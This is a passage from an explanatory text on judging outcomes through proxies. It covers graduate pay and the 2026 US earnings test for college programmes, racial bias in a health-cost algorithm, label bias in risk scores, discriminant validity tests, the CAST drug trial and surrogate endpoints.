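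The evidence for individual professions is thin. According to 80,000 Hours' *Which professions are paid too much given their value to society?*, the economists set the externality of the arts at zero because they couldn't find a plausible basis for estimating it, although they thought the arts probably benefit other people. For engineering, they found only one study, a 1991 comparison of countries. Such a comparison can't easily show whether engineers help a country to grow or whether fast-growing countries train more engineers.

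The figures are also averages for whole professions, but someone choosing a career needs to know what one more person would add. 80,000 Hours gives finance as an example of an industry that might do good on average and still do harm if it grew. Companies need banks to lend them money, but they may gain nothing from another thousand traders competing for the same profits.

Lockwood and colleagues acknowledged in the earlier version that externalities were "currently poorly measured". Their tax results also suggest that pay is only a rough guide to these externalities. In their model, adjusting income tax to encourage socially useful work brings small gains, while taxing or subsidising particular professions brings much larger ones. A surgeon and a fund manager on the same salary pay the same income tax, however different their effects on other people. The result depends heavily on the estimated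 externalities and on how workers move between professions, so it doesn't justify ranking careers. It does give a good reason not to treat a graduate's salary as a measure of what they do for society.

### Alternatives to salary

A college could ask its former students how satisfied they are with their careers. Their answers can reflect interesting work, reasonable hours and a sense of purpose, which salary doesn't measure. But people judge their careers against their expectations, so a programme that makes students more ambitious could lead them into better jobs and still leave them less satisfied.

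Unlike pay records, surveys also depend on who replies. Suppose 60 of 100 graduates are satisfied. If half of them reply but only a quarter of the other 40 do, the college gets 30 satisfied answers and 10 dissatisfied ones. It can then report that 75 percent of its graduates are satisfied when the true figure is 60 percent.

Occupation is a more factual measure. A nursing school can count how many of its graduates work as nurses. This gives graduates credit for following a calling even if it pays badly. It works less well for a history degree, which doesn't lead to any particular job. Someone would have to decide whether a museum curator counts as a greater success than a civil servant, and graduates may not agree.

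A job title also doesn't show whether someone does the work well or likes it, and existing records may not include one. The Texas earnings records list each person's industry but not their job title, so a hospital's surgeons and cleaners are recorded under the same industry.

Debt repayment shows whether graduates can afford what they borrowed. It is most useful for spotting courses that leave many people in financial trouble, and much less useful for comparing graduates who can all repay comfortably. Repayment also depends on the size of the loan, so two graduates who each earn $45,000 may be in very different positions if one owes $10,000 and the other $40,000. Students whose parents paid the fees don't appear in the figures, and some parents help to repay the loans. Where payments depend on income, a graduate with very low pay can be up to date on payments while still owing almost the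 whole loan.

Loan repayment shares some of salary's faults. Workshift, a news site about education and work, summarises research on community college students' loan repayment and earnings, and highlights the colleges' mix of programmes. A college that trains many childcare workers may do badly on both measures because childcare pays little, even if the college trains them well and the families who rely on them are delighted.

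## What happens when a government judges degrees by graduates' pay?

From 2027, the US government will test most college programmes by what their graduates earn. If a programme's graduates typically earn less than workers with less education in two years out of three, students can no longer take out federal loans to attend it.

The government wants to stop lending people money for courses that leave them no better off. No record shows directly whether a course left its students better off, so Congress and the education department had to devise a proxy. The U.S. Department of Education (2026) received 9,994 comments on its draft rule and answered the main objections in the final version, published on 1 July 2026.

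### How the test came about

Under US law, many career programmes can receive federal student aid only if they prepare students for "gainful employment". The condition covers certificate programmes at any college and nearly all programmes at for-profit colleges. Congress never defined the phrase, so the Department of Education issued four sets of rules on it between 2011 and 2023. A court struck down the first set because of its measure of loan repayment. One test in the 2023 rules compared graduates' loan payments with their pay, and the other compared their pay with that of people who had only a high school diploma. No programme lost its aid under any of the four sets.

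The government's College Scorecard website has published graduates' pay for whole colleges since 2015 and for individual programmes since 2019. Students can use it to compare courses, but a college faces no penalty for a low figure there.

An act that President Trump signed on 4 July 2025 required the Department to stop lending to students on degree courses whose graduates earn too little, at public and non-profit colleges as well as for-profit ones. The act didn't cover undergraduate certificates, so the Department used its older gainful employment powers to apply the same test to them.

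A committee that included colleges, employers and legal aid groups agreed on a draft of the rule in January 2026. The U.S. Department of Education said when it announced the final rule that its main changes after public comments were to delay the penalties for occupations that depend on tips, protect grants at some colleges that don't use federal loans, and exempt colleges that teach only students with certain disabilities.

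A failing programme loses Direct Loans, the main federal student loans. Its students can usually keep Pell Grants, which help students from poorer families and need no repayment. But if failing programmes account for more than half of a college's aided students or half of its aid money, those programmes can lose Pell Grants too.

### The formula

A programme passes if

median pay of its graduates ≥ median pay of the comparison group.

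For an undergraduate programme, the comparison group is workers aged 25 to 34 who have only a high school diploma and aren't studying. They usually come from the same state as the college, but if fewer than half of the college's students are from that state, the Department uses workers from the whole country. For a graduate programme, the comparison group is workers of the same age with only a bachelor's degree.

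The formula contains the same five choices as any other proxy.

| Choice | What the test uses | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Whose outcomes | Graduates who had federal aid, are working and aren't studying | Dropouts, graduates without aid, graduates without work |
| Which outcome | Wages and self-employment profits on tax records | Free housing, enjoyment of the work, benefits to other people |
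| When | The fourth tax year after finishing | Later growth in pay |
| Compared with what | Workers aged 25–34 with the next-lower credential | What these graduates would have earned without the course |
| How to combine them | The median | How little the lowest-paid graduates earn |

The test counts only people who finish, so a programme can pass even if most of its students drop out. It can also pass if many of its graduates have no work. Suppose three of nine graduates are out of work and earn nothing, while the other six earn $28,000, $32,000, $36,000, $40,000, $44,000 and $48,000. (The real test needs at least 30 people.) The median is $32,000 for all nine but $38,000 for the six with jobs. If the comparison group earns $35,000, the programme passes only because the test excludes the three without work. The 2023 rule counted graduates whether or not they were working.

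Many commenters thought the age band unfair because it compares recent graduates with people who have worked for longer. The Department replied that the typical student finishes a certificate at 26, an associate degree (usually two years) at 24 and a bachelor's degree at 22. Four years later they are 30, 28 and 26, all within the band. This is a good answer for certificates, whose typical graduate is in the middle of the band, but a weaker one for bachelor's degrees. A 26-year-old graduate may have worked full-time for four years, while a 30-year-old who left school at 18 may have worked for twelve.

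Commenters from beauty schools wanted the Department to wait five or ten years before measuring graduates' pay, because hairdressers need time to find regular clients. The Department cited research on cosmetology and massage graduates showing that their pay rises by only about $1,000 after inflation between the fourth and fifth years. It also said that borrowers have to start repaying in the first year, and that a ten-year measure might reflect a course that has since changed.

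### Small programmes and missing data

If fewer than 30 graduates qualify, the Department adds those from the year before, then from the two years before that, and then from closely related programmes at the same college. If there are still too few, it doesn't run the test.

The Department argues that requiring two failures in three years protects programmes from one unusual year. This protection is weaker for small programmes. Suppose a programme has ten qualifying graduates a year. Its first test needs four years of graduates, or 40 people, and its second replaces only the ten from the earliest year. The other 30 count again with the same pay, apart from an adjustment for inflation, so a second failure adds little new evidence.

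Graduate programmes have a different problem, which is that the survey data used to judge them are sometimes too sparse. Programmes at colleges with mostly local students only have to match the lowest of three medians, one of which covers people in the same state with a bachelor's degree in the same field. Where the Census Bureau's survey includes fewer than 16 such people, the Department will set that median at $1, so the programme passes automatically. The Department estimates that the survey data are unreliable for about 2,650 graduate programmes.

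### Better off than without the course?

The test compares graduates with other people, so it can't show whether graduates earn "more than if they had never enrolled". The U.S. Department of Education's fact sheet on the rule, *Trump Administration Implements Accountability Provisions of the Working Families Tax Cuts Act* (2026), claims that programmes must now show this. Here are two invented programmes in a state where workers with only a high school diploma earn $34,000.

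| Programme | Graduates' pay without it | Graduates' pay with it | Gain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Childcare | $22,000 | $30,000 | $8,000 | Fails |
| Business | $45,000 | $43,000 | −$2,000 | Passes |

Because the test measures the level of graduates' pay and not the value added, it fails the childcare programme, which raised its students' pay by more than a third, and passes the business programme, whose students would have earned more without it.

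Several commenters suggested comparing each graduate's pay before and after the course. The Department gave some good reasons for refusing. Many students come straight from school and have no earlier pay worth measuring. Others enrol because their pay has recently fallen, so even a useless course would appear to raise it. Congress had also specified the comparison group, and another law forbids the government from building a database that tracks individual students.

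Other commenters asked for adjustments for race and sex, because some groups earn less than others with the same qualifications. The Department cited studies in which the mix of students didn't explain differences in pay between programmes, once researchers accounted for the state and the type of programme. It added that the comparison group contains a similar mix of people, and that treating programmes differently by race would be illegal. The claim about a similar mix is doubtful for a course that attracts mostly women, since its graduates' pay is compared with a median that includes men.

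When one commenter complained that the method did not meet the Department's own standards for research, the Department replied that the framework "is not an experiment". That fairly describes what Congress ordered, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim in the fact sheet.

### Which programmes are likely to fail?

*New Earnings Test Will Have Limited but Concentrated Impact* (Blake, 2026) reports projections by a research centre at American University. About 488,900 students attend programmes that the centre expects to fail, or 2.5 percent of the 19.9 million who receive federal aid. Undergraduate certificate courses have 60 percent of the students in programmes expected to fail, but only 10 percent of all students with aid. About 15 percent of certificate students are therefore on a course likely to fail, compared with about 1 percent of other students with aid.

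Many of the certificates are in cosmetology, allied health and medical administration. Among graduate programmes, the failures are most concentrated in mental health and social services. The five largest of the mental health programmes belong to colleges that teach mainly online, such as Grand Canyon University and Capella University.

The Department expects bachelor's degrees in the fine arts to fail at relatively high rates, and commenters calculated from its data that about 93 percent of cosmetology programmes would fail the draft test. Many objections also concern music, theatre and early childhood programmes, because their graduates often earn little. The Department expects the final rule to affect 3.9 percent of undergraduates in religious programmes, compared with 7.8 percent under the 2023 rule.

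Overall, the Department expects about 5 percent of programmes to fail, while the other projection is that 2.5 percent of students are in failing programmes. Both figures can be right if failing programmes have fewer students than average.

Estimates of the number of students affected can differ for other reasons too. Including graduates without work usually lowers median pay and increases the number of failing programmes. Estimates also depend on whether "affected" means attending a failing programme or losing a loan. Some commenters cited Department data showing that about 40 percent of students in failing career programmes rely only on Pell Grants. If the same were true of the roughly 293,000 certificate students in the new projection, about 117,000 of them would have no loan to lose.

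Some programmes can also fail without an immediate penalty. About 77 percent of cosmetology programmes qualify for at least a year's delay because their graduates earn tips. Other beauty schools don't use federal loans in the first place. They make up about 86 percent of beauty schools in Texas, according to one study that the Department cites.

### Dropping the debt test

The act exposed many degree courses to a possible penalty for the first time, yet the Department expects more students overall to attend programmes that qualify for aid than under the 2023 rule. It estimates the extra cost at $1.5 billion for loans and $8.8 billion for Pell Grants over ten years.

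Career programmes no longer face a test of their graduates' debt, only one of their pay. The new test also measures pay a year later than the old one and ignores graduates without work, so more certificates pass. Those that fail usually lose only loans, whereas the 2023 rule would have taken away their grants too.

It is hard to say how much of the increase comes from dropping the debt test. In one analysis, the Department found that keeping the test would add only 0.1 percentage points to the share of programmes that fail and 0.3 points to the share of students in them. It concluded that the test wasn't worth the extra reporting, but acknowledged that its budget estimate implies a larger effect.

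Even if the debt test would catch few extra programmes, it takes account of what graduates owe, which a pay test doesn't. If the pay threshold is $35,000, two programmes whose graduates earn $36,000 both pass, though one leaves its graduates owing $5,000 each and the other $45,000. The Department's main answer is that new limits on borrowing, especially for graduate students, make very large debts less likely.

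### Low pay and public service

Commenters asked the Department to exempt programmes in early childhood education, social work, counselling, the arts and other fields that benefit society, or at least set lower thresholds for them. Some of these fields already have too few workers. Hundreds of commenters wanted colleges to be able to show their value in other ways, such as student satisfaction, completion rates or the share of students who pass a licensing exam.

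The Department replied that a measure has to be consistent across programmes and come from reliable records, and that nobody collects data on satisfaction or long-term career progress in this way. It agreed that information on completion and licensing is useful to students, but said Congress had chosen earnings. It also said that commenters had offered no fair way to measure benefits to society, and that it couldn't judge whether electrical engineers have more social value than musicians.

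Nobody has a good measure of these benefits, even for whole professions. But leaving them out in effect counts them as worth nothing, so the test isn't neutral.

The Department's better argument is that the test determines who can borrow. Childcare workers' work benefits other people's children, but that benefit doesn't help the workers repay their loans. This is a good reason not to lend them large sums, but it would justify a test of debt more than a test of pay alone. Some commenters proposed exempting undergraduate certificates whose students typically owe less than $10,000. The Department refused because the exemption would be unrelated to the earnings that Congress wanted it to measure.

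Another commenter feared that public universities would close programmes in subjects such as anthropology and sociology, whose graduates often work for governments or charities. The Department thought it "fitting and beneficial" for colleges to consider the economic value of what they teach. It also pointed out that the test excludes anyone who is still studying four years later, so low pay during a doctorate doesn't count against a bachelor's degree. This exclusion helps a sociology department that sends many students to graduate school, but not one whose graduates go straight into social services.

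### Artists, tips and tax returns

Many artists work for themselves, and the test counts only what is left after business expenses. Commenters wanted the Department to count everything an artist takes in. The Department replied with the example of someone who buys goods for $950,000 and sells them for $1,000,000. That person has at most $50,000 to live on, so counting the full million would be absurd.

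It also declined to count free room and board during an artist's residency, goods artists receive in exchange for their work, and some royalties. It reasoned that people can't repay loans with free meals, and that such income is probably too rare to change a programme's median. But if most of a theatre programme's graduates get part of their living this way, its median will be too low.

Missing income matters more because graduates' pay comes from tax records, while the comparison group's pay comes from the Census Bureau's survey, in which people report their own earnings. Hairdressers who leave tips off their tax returns therefore lower their programme's median without lowering the threshold.

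Commenters cited a study suggesting that unreported tips come to about 8 percent of income in these jobs. When the Department added 8 percent to cosmetology graduates' pay, the programmes' failure rate fell by only 8 or 9 percentage points. If about 93 percent would otherwise fail, most would still fail. The Department nevertheless delayed the penalties for 20 fields of study, because a new tax break on tips gives people more reason to report them from 2026.

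Commenters also complained that the survey may count people with a vocational certificate as having only a high school diploma, which would raise the threshold. The Department confirmed an analysis showing that about 9 percent of high school graduates also hold a certificate, and that including them raises the median by only about $200. That difference could still decide the result for a programme very close to the threshold.

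### Local wages

If a rural college is in a state with a large city, its graduates' pay has to match a statewide median that includes city wages, even if they stay in the countryside. The Department replied that Congress had chosen state figures. It concluded that Congress had left regional differences out of the earnings test on purpose, because the same act allowed for them in grants for short job-training courses.

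The Department expects 3.9 percent of programmes in rural areas to fail, up from 3.4 percent under the 2023 rule, mainly because the new test covers degrees at public colleges. A commenter from Wyoming objected that high school graduates can start in the state's oil fields on more than $60,000 a year, which makes the threshold unusually high. The Department checked the 86 Wyoming programmes that it expected to test and that had pay data, and only two seemed likely to fail.

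High local wages may therefore cause few failures. But we can't tell from the count whether those two programmes are bad. They might pass with the same graduates on the same pay in a state where people without degrees earn less.

### England's alternative

The Office for Students, which regulates universities in England, judges degrees by what graduates do rather than what they earn. Graduates report this in a national survey about 15 months after they finish. The regulator counts professional or managerial work, further study and a few other outcomes, such as caring for a relative, as good. It generally expects at least 60 percent of full-time students on a first degree to achieve one of these outcomes.

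This measure treats some graduates very differently from how the US test does. In England, a social worker counts as a success however little the job pays, but a train driver doesn't, even though train drivers there are well paid. Graduates in further study help a university's figures in England, while the US test leaves them out.

The English measure would address many of the complaints from American social work programmes, but it would be less suited to a drama graduate who spends two years working in a café between auditions. Its results also depend on who replies to the survey and which jobs officials class as professional. Like the US test, it measures how graduates are doing rather than how much the university helped them. The English regulator considers a university's circumstances before deciding whether to act, whereas a US college that fails the test can appeal only over errors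 in the calculation.

### Waiting for the first results

Colleges had to send in their first data by 1 October 2026, and the U.S. Department of Education plans to run the first test in early 2027. A programme that fails in both 2027 and 2028 could lose its loans in the 2028–29 academic year.

Nobody can be sure which programmes will fail until the first results arrive. The projections use older pay data, and the Department still has to check each college's list of graduates. It also has to work out where the college's students come from to decide whether to use the state or the national threshold.

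The number of students who lose loans will depend on what colleges do after a first failure. A college can stop students from borrowing for the programme for at least five years, which protects its Pell Grants. It can also close the programme gradually while current students finish, or do nothing and hope to pass next time. If a college gives up loans voluntarily, its students can't borrow for the programme, even though it never officially counts as "low-earning".

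Colleges that try to teach better will wait years for any improvement to affect their results on the test. The first round uses the 2025 pay of people who finished in 2020–21, before Congress passed the act. The pay of students who finished in 2025–26 won't enter the calculation until early 2032.

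## How can a proxy be checked against the goal it stands for?

A government that judges degrees by graduates' pay assumes that pay is a good enough guide to whether a degree was worth having. Researchers can partly test an assumption like this, even without a full record of the goal. They can measure something closer to the goal for a sample of people and compare it with the proxy. They can look for signs that the proxy mainly predicts something else, such as race or age. They can also run an experiment that changes the proxy and see whether the goal changes too. A proxy can do well on one check and badly on another, so the choice of check depends on how the decision-maker plans to use the proxy.

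### A better measure on a sample

Many American health systems offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments, to patients with complicated illnesses. They use commercial algorithms to choose these patients, and by industry estimates such algorithms score about 200 million people a year. The goal is to find the people who need the help most. But one widely used algorithm predicts how much each patient's care will cost, because insurers already record costs and sick people's care usually costs more.

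Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, tested this algorithm at a large academic hospital. They had the scores of 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients from 2013 to 2015, along with insurance claims, diagnoses and laboratory results. They could therefore compare the costs and health of patients with the same score over the following year.

The algorithm looked fair when judged by costs, but not when judged by health. Among patients with the top 5 percent of scores, Black patients later cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. At the 97th percentile, where the hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes and anaemia than White patients with the same scores.

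The algorithm didn't use race. The gap arose because care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, but the researchers suggest that some patients found it harder to travel to appointments or get time off work, and that some trusted doctors less or got worse treatment from them. Cost therefore reflected how easily people could get care as well as how much they needed.

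The researchers ran a simulation to estimate how much this mattered. Whenever a White patient above the cutoff was healthier than a Black patient below it, they swapped the two, stopping when patients of both races at the cutoff were equally sick. The share of patients above the cutoff who were Black rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. No real algorithm could make these swaps, because they depended on patients' health after the algorithm had scored them. For a more realistic figure, the researchers trained three new algorithms in the same way, each to predict a different outcome, and looked at the 3 percent of patients each scored highest.

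| Outcome the algorithm predicts | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The Black share of the top group nearly doubled when the algorithm predicted illness instead of cost. Someone who looked only at overall accuracy might have missed how much this choice mattered, because each algorithm predicted its own outcome best but the others reasonably well.

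Doctors reviewed patients who scored above the 55th percentile before enrolling them, so they could have corrected the scores, but they corrected very little. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black. That share would have been 18.3 percent if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9 percent if it had picked those with the worst predicted health.

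The company that made the algorithm repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. It then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a combination of cost and health. Black patients had more chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores, and the new version cut this excess by 84 percent.

A count of chronic conditions is closer to medical need than cost is, but it is still a proxy. A condition enters the record only after a doctor diagnoses it, so people who rarely see a doctor can look healthier than they are. If Black patients are underdiagnosed more often, the true gap was larger than the measured one. The laboratory results partly avoid this problem because a blood test doesn't depend on a doctor's opinion, though a doctor still has to order it. Comparing a proxy with a better measure reveals only the faults that the two don't share.

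Need may itself be a proxy. The hospital wants to help the patients who will benefit most, and Obermeyer and colleagues note that health systems assume these are the patients with the greatest needs. The experiment with financial aid reminders showed that this kind of assumption can be wrong.

The better measure doesn't have to cover everyone. Suppose a college that judges courses by salary interviews 150 graduates from each of two courses, all on similar pay. In one group 70 percent call their careers worthwhile, and in the other 50 percent do. With groups this size, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than 11 percentage points. Three hundred interviews are too few to train most algorithms but enough to show a difference between the courses that salary doesn't reflect.

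Someone has to suspect a problem with a proxy before they pay for interviews to check it. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, a consensus statement, therefore recommends that publishers of health datasets identify any labels at high risk of bias, including those that rely on proxies. One example is using health-care cost to estimate need.

### When extra information makes predictions worse

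*Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) shows that giving an algorithm more information can make its predictions worse when the recorded outcome is biased. Analysts often include everything they have, expecting the algorithm to ignore whatever doesn't help. The paper's main example is an algorithm that predicts arrests as a proxy for crimes, because nobody has a record of all crimes.

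Two invented people have the same arrest record, but one is from a heavily policed neighbourhood and the other is from a lightly policed one. People in both places commit four offences a year on average, and someone who commits more or fewer in one year tends to move halfway back to that average in the next.

| | Heavily policed | Lightly policed |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests last year | 2 | 2 |
| Share of offences that lead to arrest | 50% | 20% |
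| Offences last year | 4 | 10 |
| Expected offences next year | 4 | 7 |
| Expected arrests next year | 2.0 | 1.4 |

An algorithm given only past arrests rates the two people as equal risks. If it is also given each person's neighbourhood, it predicts arrests more accurately and rates the first person as the greater risk, although the second will probably commit more offences.

A little algebra shows when an extra predictor, Z, does harm. Suppose the proxy Y and the goal V are on the same scale. Among people who are alike in everything else the algorithm uses, one more unit of Z goes with g more units of Y and b more units of V. If the predictions change in a straight line with Z, then adding Z changes the average squared error in predicting V by

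g × (g − 2b) × (variance of Z among people who are otherwise alike).

When Y differs from V only by random error, g equals b and the change is negative, so the extra information helps. When g and b have opposite signs, as in the example, the change is positive and predictions of V get worse. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove this second result and recommend leaving out any predictor that meets the condition. The formula also implies that a predictor can make predictions worse when the signs match, if the proxy exaggerates the predictor's importance more than twofold.

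The analyst can calculate g from the records, but b depends on the goal. The researchers had 25,918 felony cases from one American county but no record of undetected crime, so they simulated future offending under a range of assumptions. Leaving out the neighbourhood improved the predictions under some assumptions and worsened them under others. The analyst could settle whether leaving it out helps by estimating b from a small sample with a better measure of the goal.

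They had such a measure for health care. They trained two algorithms to predict cost, one with 150 predictors and one with 128, which left out past costs, age, sex and race. At every programme size they tried, the algorithm with fewer predictors found more of the patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and it also chose more Black patients. They used an artificial copy of the data from Obermeyer and colleagues, made to protect patients' privacy, so the result needs to be confirmed with real records. But it suggests that organisations that can't change the outcome they predict could improve their choices by leaving out some predictors.

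This finding limits the advice from Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues that colleges should let a formula use applicants' backgrounds. Their advice makes sense if grades are close to what the college cares about. If professors mark one group unfairly, a formula that uses group membership will predict the unfair marks more accurately.

### Is the score predicting something else?

An analyst who has no better measure of the goal may still know what a score should not predict. As Coston (2026) recalls in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, St George's Medical School once used an algorithm that screened out women and racial minorities, a bias it had learned from past admissions decisions. Checking its predictions against more of those decisions would not have exposed the bias, because the decisions were biased in the same way.

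Psychologists say that a measure has discriminant validity if it does not capture things it isn't meant to measure. A questionnaire about depression, for example, should predict depression better than it predicts anxiety. Coston turned this idea into a statistical test for algorithms and tried it on one that uses law school applicants' test scores and undergraduate grades to predict whether they will get above-median grades in their first year. She accepted three outcomes as reasonable signs of success, namely first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam. The test asks whether the algorithm predicts these outcomes better than it predicts a student's gender or race. For gender, the steps are:

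1. Use one set of students to convert the algorithm's score into a probability for each of the four outcomes. This step is called calibration.
2. For each student in a second set, take p, the probability given to what turned out to be true, and calculate the loss, −ln(p). A confident wrong prediction has a large loss.
3. Rank the four losses for each student, from 1 for the best-predicted outcome to 4 for the worst.
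4. Average the rank of gender over all the students.
5. Shuffle each student's four losses at random among the outcomes, many times over, and count how often the shuffled average is at least as high as the real one.

Here are invented figures for one man who passed the bar exam and had above-median grades throughout.

| Outcome | Probability given to the truth | Loss | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar exam | 95% | 0.05 | 1 |
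| Final grades | 65% | 0.43 | 2 |
| First-year grades | 60% | 0.51 | 3 |
| Gender | 57% | 0.56 | 4 |

If the algorithm predicted gender and the other outcomes equally well, gender's average rank would be about 2.5. The algorithm passes if shuffling would produce an average as high as the real one less than 5 percent of the time. The limit is stricter for an analyst who runs several tests. An algorithm that doesn't pass may be predicting the wrong thing, or the sample may be too small to tell.

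The law school algorithm passed the test for gender, which was the worst-predicted outcome for 45.7 percent of students and the best-predicted for 2.4 percent. It didn't pass for race, which was the best-predicted outcome for 91 percent. Coston also tested a version trained with other researchers' methods to hide race, and it didn't pass either.

The race result is weaker evidence than it looks, because 93 percent of the people in the data were white. Suppose a score contains no information about race or grades. After calibration, it gives everyone a 93 percent chance of being white and a 50 percent chance of above-median grades. The loss for race is then 0.07 for every white student, while the loss for grades is 0.69, so race counts as better predicted than grades for 93 percent of students. Because this happens even after calibration, the test can't show how much information about race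 remained in the version trained to hide it.

Another figure in the study avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on group size. A randomly chosen white student had a higher score than a randomly chosen non-white student 89 percent of the time. A student with above-median first-year grades had a higher score than one with below-median grades only 63 percent of the time. For gender, the figure was 50 percent, the same as guessing. So there is good reason to worry that the original algorithm separates students by race more than by success. It may still be useful for finding good students, because grades are a noisy measure of success and harder to predict than a fixed characteristic.

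Coston then tested COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, with data from Broward County in Florida. The intended outcome was re-arrest within two years. The scores failed the test when she compared re-arrest with being under 25, and narrowly failed for race, with a p-value of 0.0255 against a limit of 0.025. The age result may have the same weakness as the law school one, because well under half of the defendants were under 25. Passing wouldn't have shown that COMPAS predicts crime, because re-arrest also depends on where the police look, and the test can't detect a fault in an outcome that the analyst has accepted as reasonable.

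A college could similarly check a score that is supposed to predict career success. If the score predicted parents' income better than it predicted any later achievement, the college would have reason to stop using it until it understood why.

### Does changing the proxy change the goal?

A proxy that predicts the goal well in existing records may fail once someone acts on it. Wisconsin's schools used a system that predicted which pupils would drop out, but a study suggested that it had little or no effect on pupils' success, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025). The paper contrasts this with a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, where an advising programme that used student data raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points. That trial measured graduation itself, so the university didn't have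 to assume that better predictions would help.

An intervention can also move a proxy and its goal in opposite directions. Guerdan and colleagues point out that enrolling patients in a treatment programme can raise their medical costs while improving their health. A hospital that judged the programme by its patients' costs might wrongly conclude that it made them sicker and close it.

The best-known medical example is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST. People whose hearts produce frequent extra beats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. Drugs could suppress the extra beats, so it seemed reasonable that they would save lives. To test this, CAST's organisers took patients whose extra beats the drugs had suppressed and randomly gave them either the drug or a placebo.

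The trial of two drugs, encainide and flecainide, was stopped because too many patients taking them were dying. The final figures cover an average of ten months of follow-up, according to NEJM Journal Watch.

| Group | Patients | Deaths | Share who died |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encainide or flecainide | 755 | 63 | 8.3% |
| Placebo | 743 | 26 | 3.5% |

That is about one extra death for every 21 people who took the drugs. About two-thirds of the deaths in the trial came from disturbances of the heart's rhythm, the problem doctors had hoped to prevent. Pratt and Moye report in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* that, in the interim results, deaths of this kind were 3.6 times as common on the drugs as on the placebo. They found this especially surprising because the patients had started at only moderate risk.

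If the researchers had counted only extra beats, they would have concluded that both drugs worked. Data on untreated patients would not have revealed this mistake, because extra beats did predict death in those patients. The researchers discovered it only because they assigned the drugs at random and counted deaths.

### Prentice's conditions

Medical researchers call an early or easy measure a surrogate when they use it to judge a treatment's effect on a later or harder one. In 1989, the year of the first CAST results, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a definition of a valid surrogate. Whenever a trial tests whether a treatment affects the surrogate, it should also be a valid test of whether the treatment affects the real outcome. Statisticians usually turn his definition into four conditions:

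- The treatment changes the surrogate.
- The treatment changes the real outcome.
- The surrogate is related to the real outcome.
- Among people with the same value of the surrogate, the real outcome is no better or worse for those who had the treatment.

With T for treatment, Y for the surrogate and V for the real outcome, the last condition is

P(V | Y, T) = P(V | Y).

This condition means that once we know someone's surrogate, knowing whether they had the treatment doesn't help us predict their outcome. It is the hardest condition to meet, because it fails whenever the treatment affects the outcome other than through the surrogate. In CAST, suppressing extra heartbeats should have reduced deaths if that was all the drugs did. Deaths rose, so either the drugs did something else too, or suppressing the beats was itself harmful.

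Test scores failed the same condition for the nonurban charter schools in Massachusetts, which lowered scores but raised college graduation.

Researchers can check Prentice's conditions only in a trial that records both the surrogate and the real outcome. Even then, they can miss a difference in outcome between treated and untreated people with the same surrogate value, especially if the trial is small. A surrogate that works for one drug may also fail for another with different side effects.

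A more convincing check compares results across many trials. If the treatments that improve the proxy most also tend to improve the outcome most, researchers have some basis for trusting the proxy for a new treatment of the same kind. The Texas charter study made a similar comparison between each school's effect on college entry and its effect on earnings.

### A perfect correlation and a harmful treatment

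A proxy can correlate strongly with the goal and still be an unsafe substitute for it. Suppose each extra point on the proxy corresponds to half a point on the goal. A treatment raises everyone's proxy score by 2, which would raise the goal by 1, but its side effect lowers the goal by 3, so the goal falls by 2 overall. Here are invented scores for four people, with and without the treatment.

| Person | Proxy, untreated | Goal, untreated | Proxy, treated | Goal, treated |
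|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 11 | 4 | 9 |
| Second | 4 | 12 | 6 | 10 |
| Third | 6 | 13 | 8 | 11 |
| Fourth | 8 | 14 | 10 | 12 |

A proxy can correlate perfectly with the goal among both treated and untreated people, even when the treatment improves everyone's proxy and makes everyone worse off. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. A school could produce it by replacing ordinary lessons with drills for an admissions test, if the drills raised scores a little but taught pupils less than the lessons would have.

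Even without side effects, a treatment can improve a proxy without helping the goal if both depend on something else. Extra heartbeats and sudden death, for example, may both result from a badly damaged heart. Reducing the extra heartbeats would then do nothing to prevent sudden death, and even a small side effect would make the treatment harmful.

The paradox can also occur when the treatment has no side effects, if it raises the proxy for some people and lowers it for others. Suppose a treatment raises the proxy by 4 points for half the population, whose goal doesn't depend on it, and lowers it by 1 point for the other half, who lose 2 points of the goal for every point of the proxy they lose. The average proxy rises by 1.5 points while the average goal falls by 1.

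### The surrogate index

One early measure will rarely capture everything a treatment does, but several together might. Susan Athey, Raj Chetty and colleagues (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, suggest combining them. An analyst first takes records of people whose early and long-term outcomes are both known, and fits a formula that predicts the long-term outcome from the early ones. This prediction is the index. The analyst then calculates the index for everyone in a new experiment, as soon as their early outcomes are available, and compares the two groups:

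estimated long-term effect = average index with the treatment − average index without it.

Suppose older records show that each extra quarter of a year worked in the first 18 months goes with three extra quarters worked over nine years. If a training course adds 0.4 quarters of work in the first 18 months, the index predicts a gain of 1.2 quarters over nine years.

This is correct on average under three assumptions. Assignment to the treatment must be random, or as good as random. The treatment must affect the long-term outcome only through the early outcomes in the index, which is Prentice's last condition applied to a group of measures. The early outcomes must predict the long-term one the same way in the older records as in the new experiment.

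Adding measures makes the second assumption easier to believe. In the table of four people, an index with a separate measure of the side effect would correctly predict that the goal falls by 2, if the older records included people who had the same side effect. If nobody has measured the side effect, adding measures of other things won't fix the problem.

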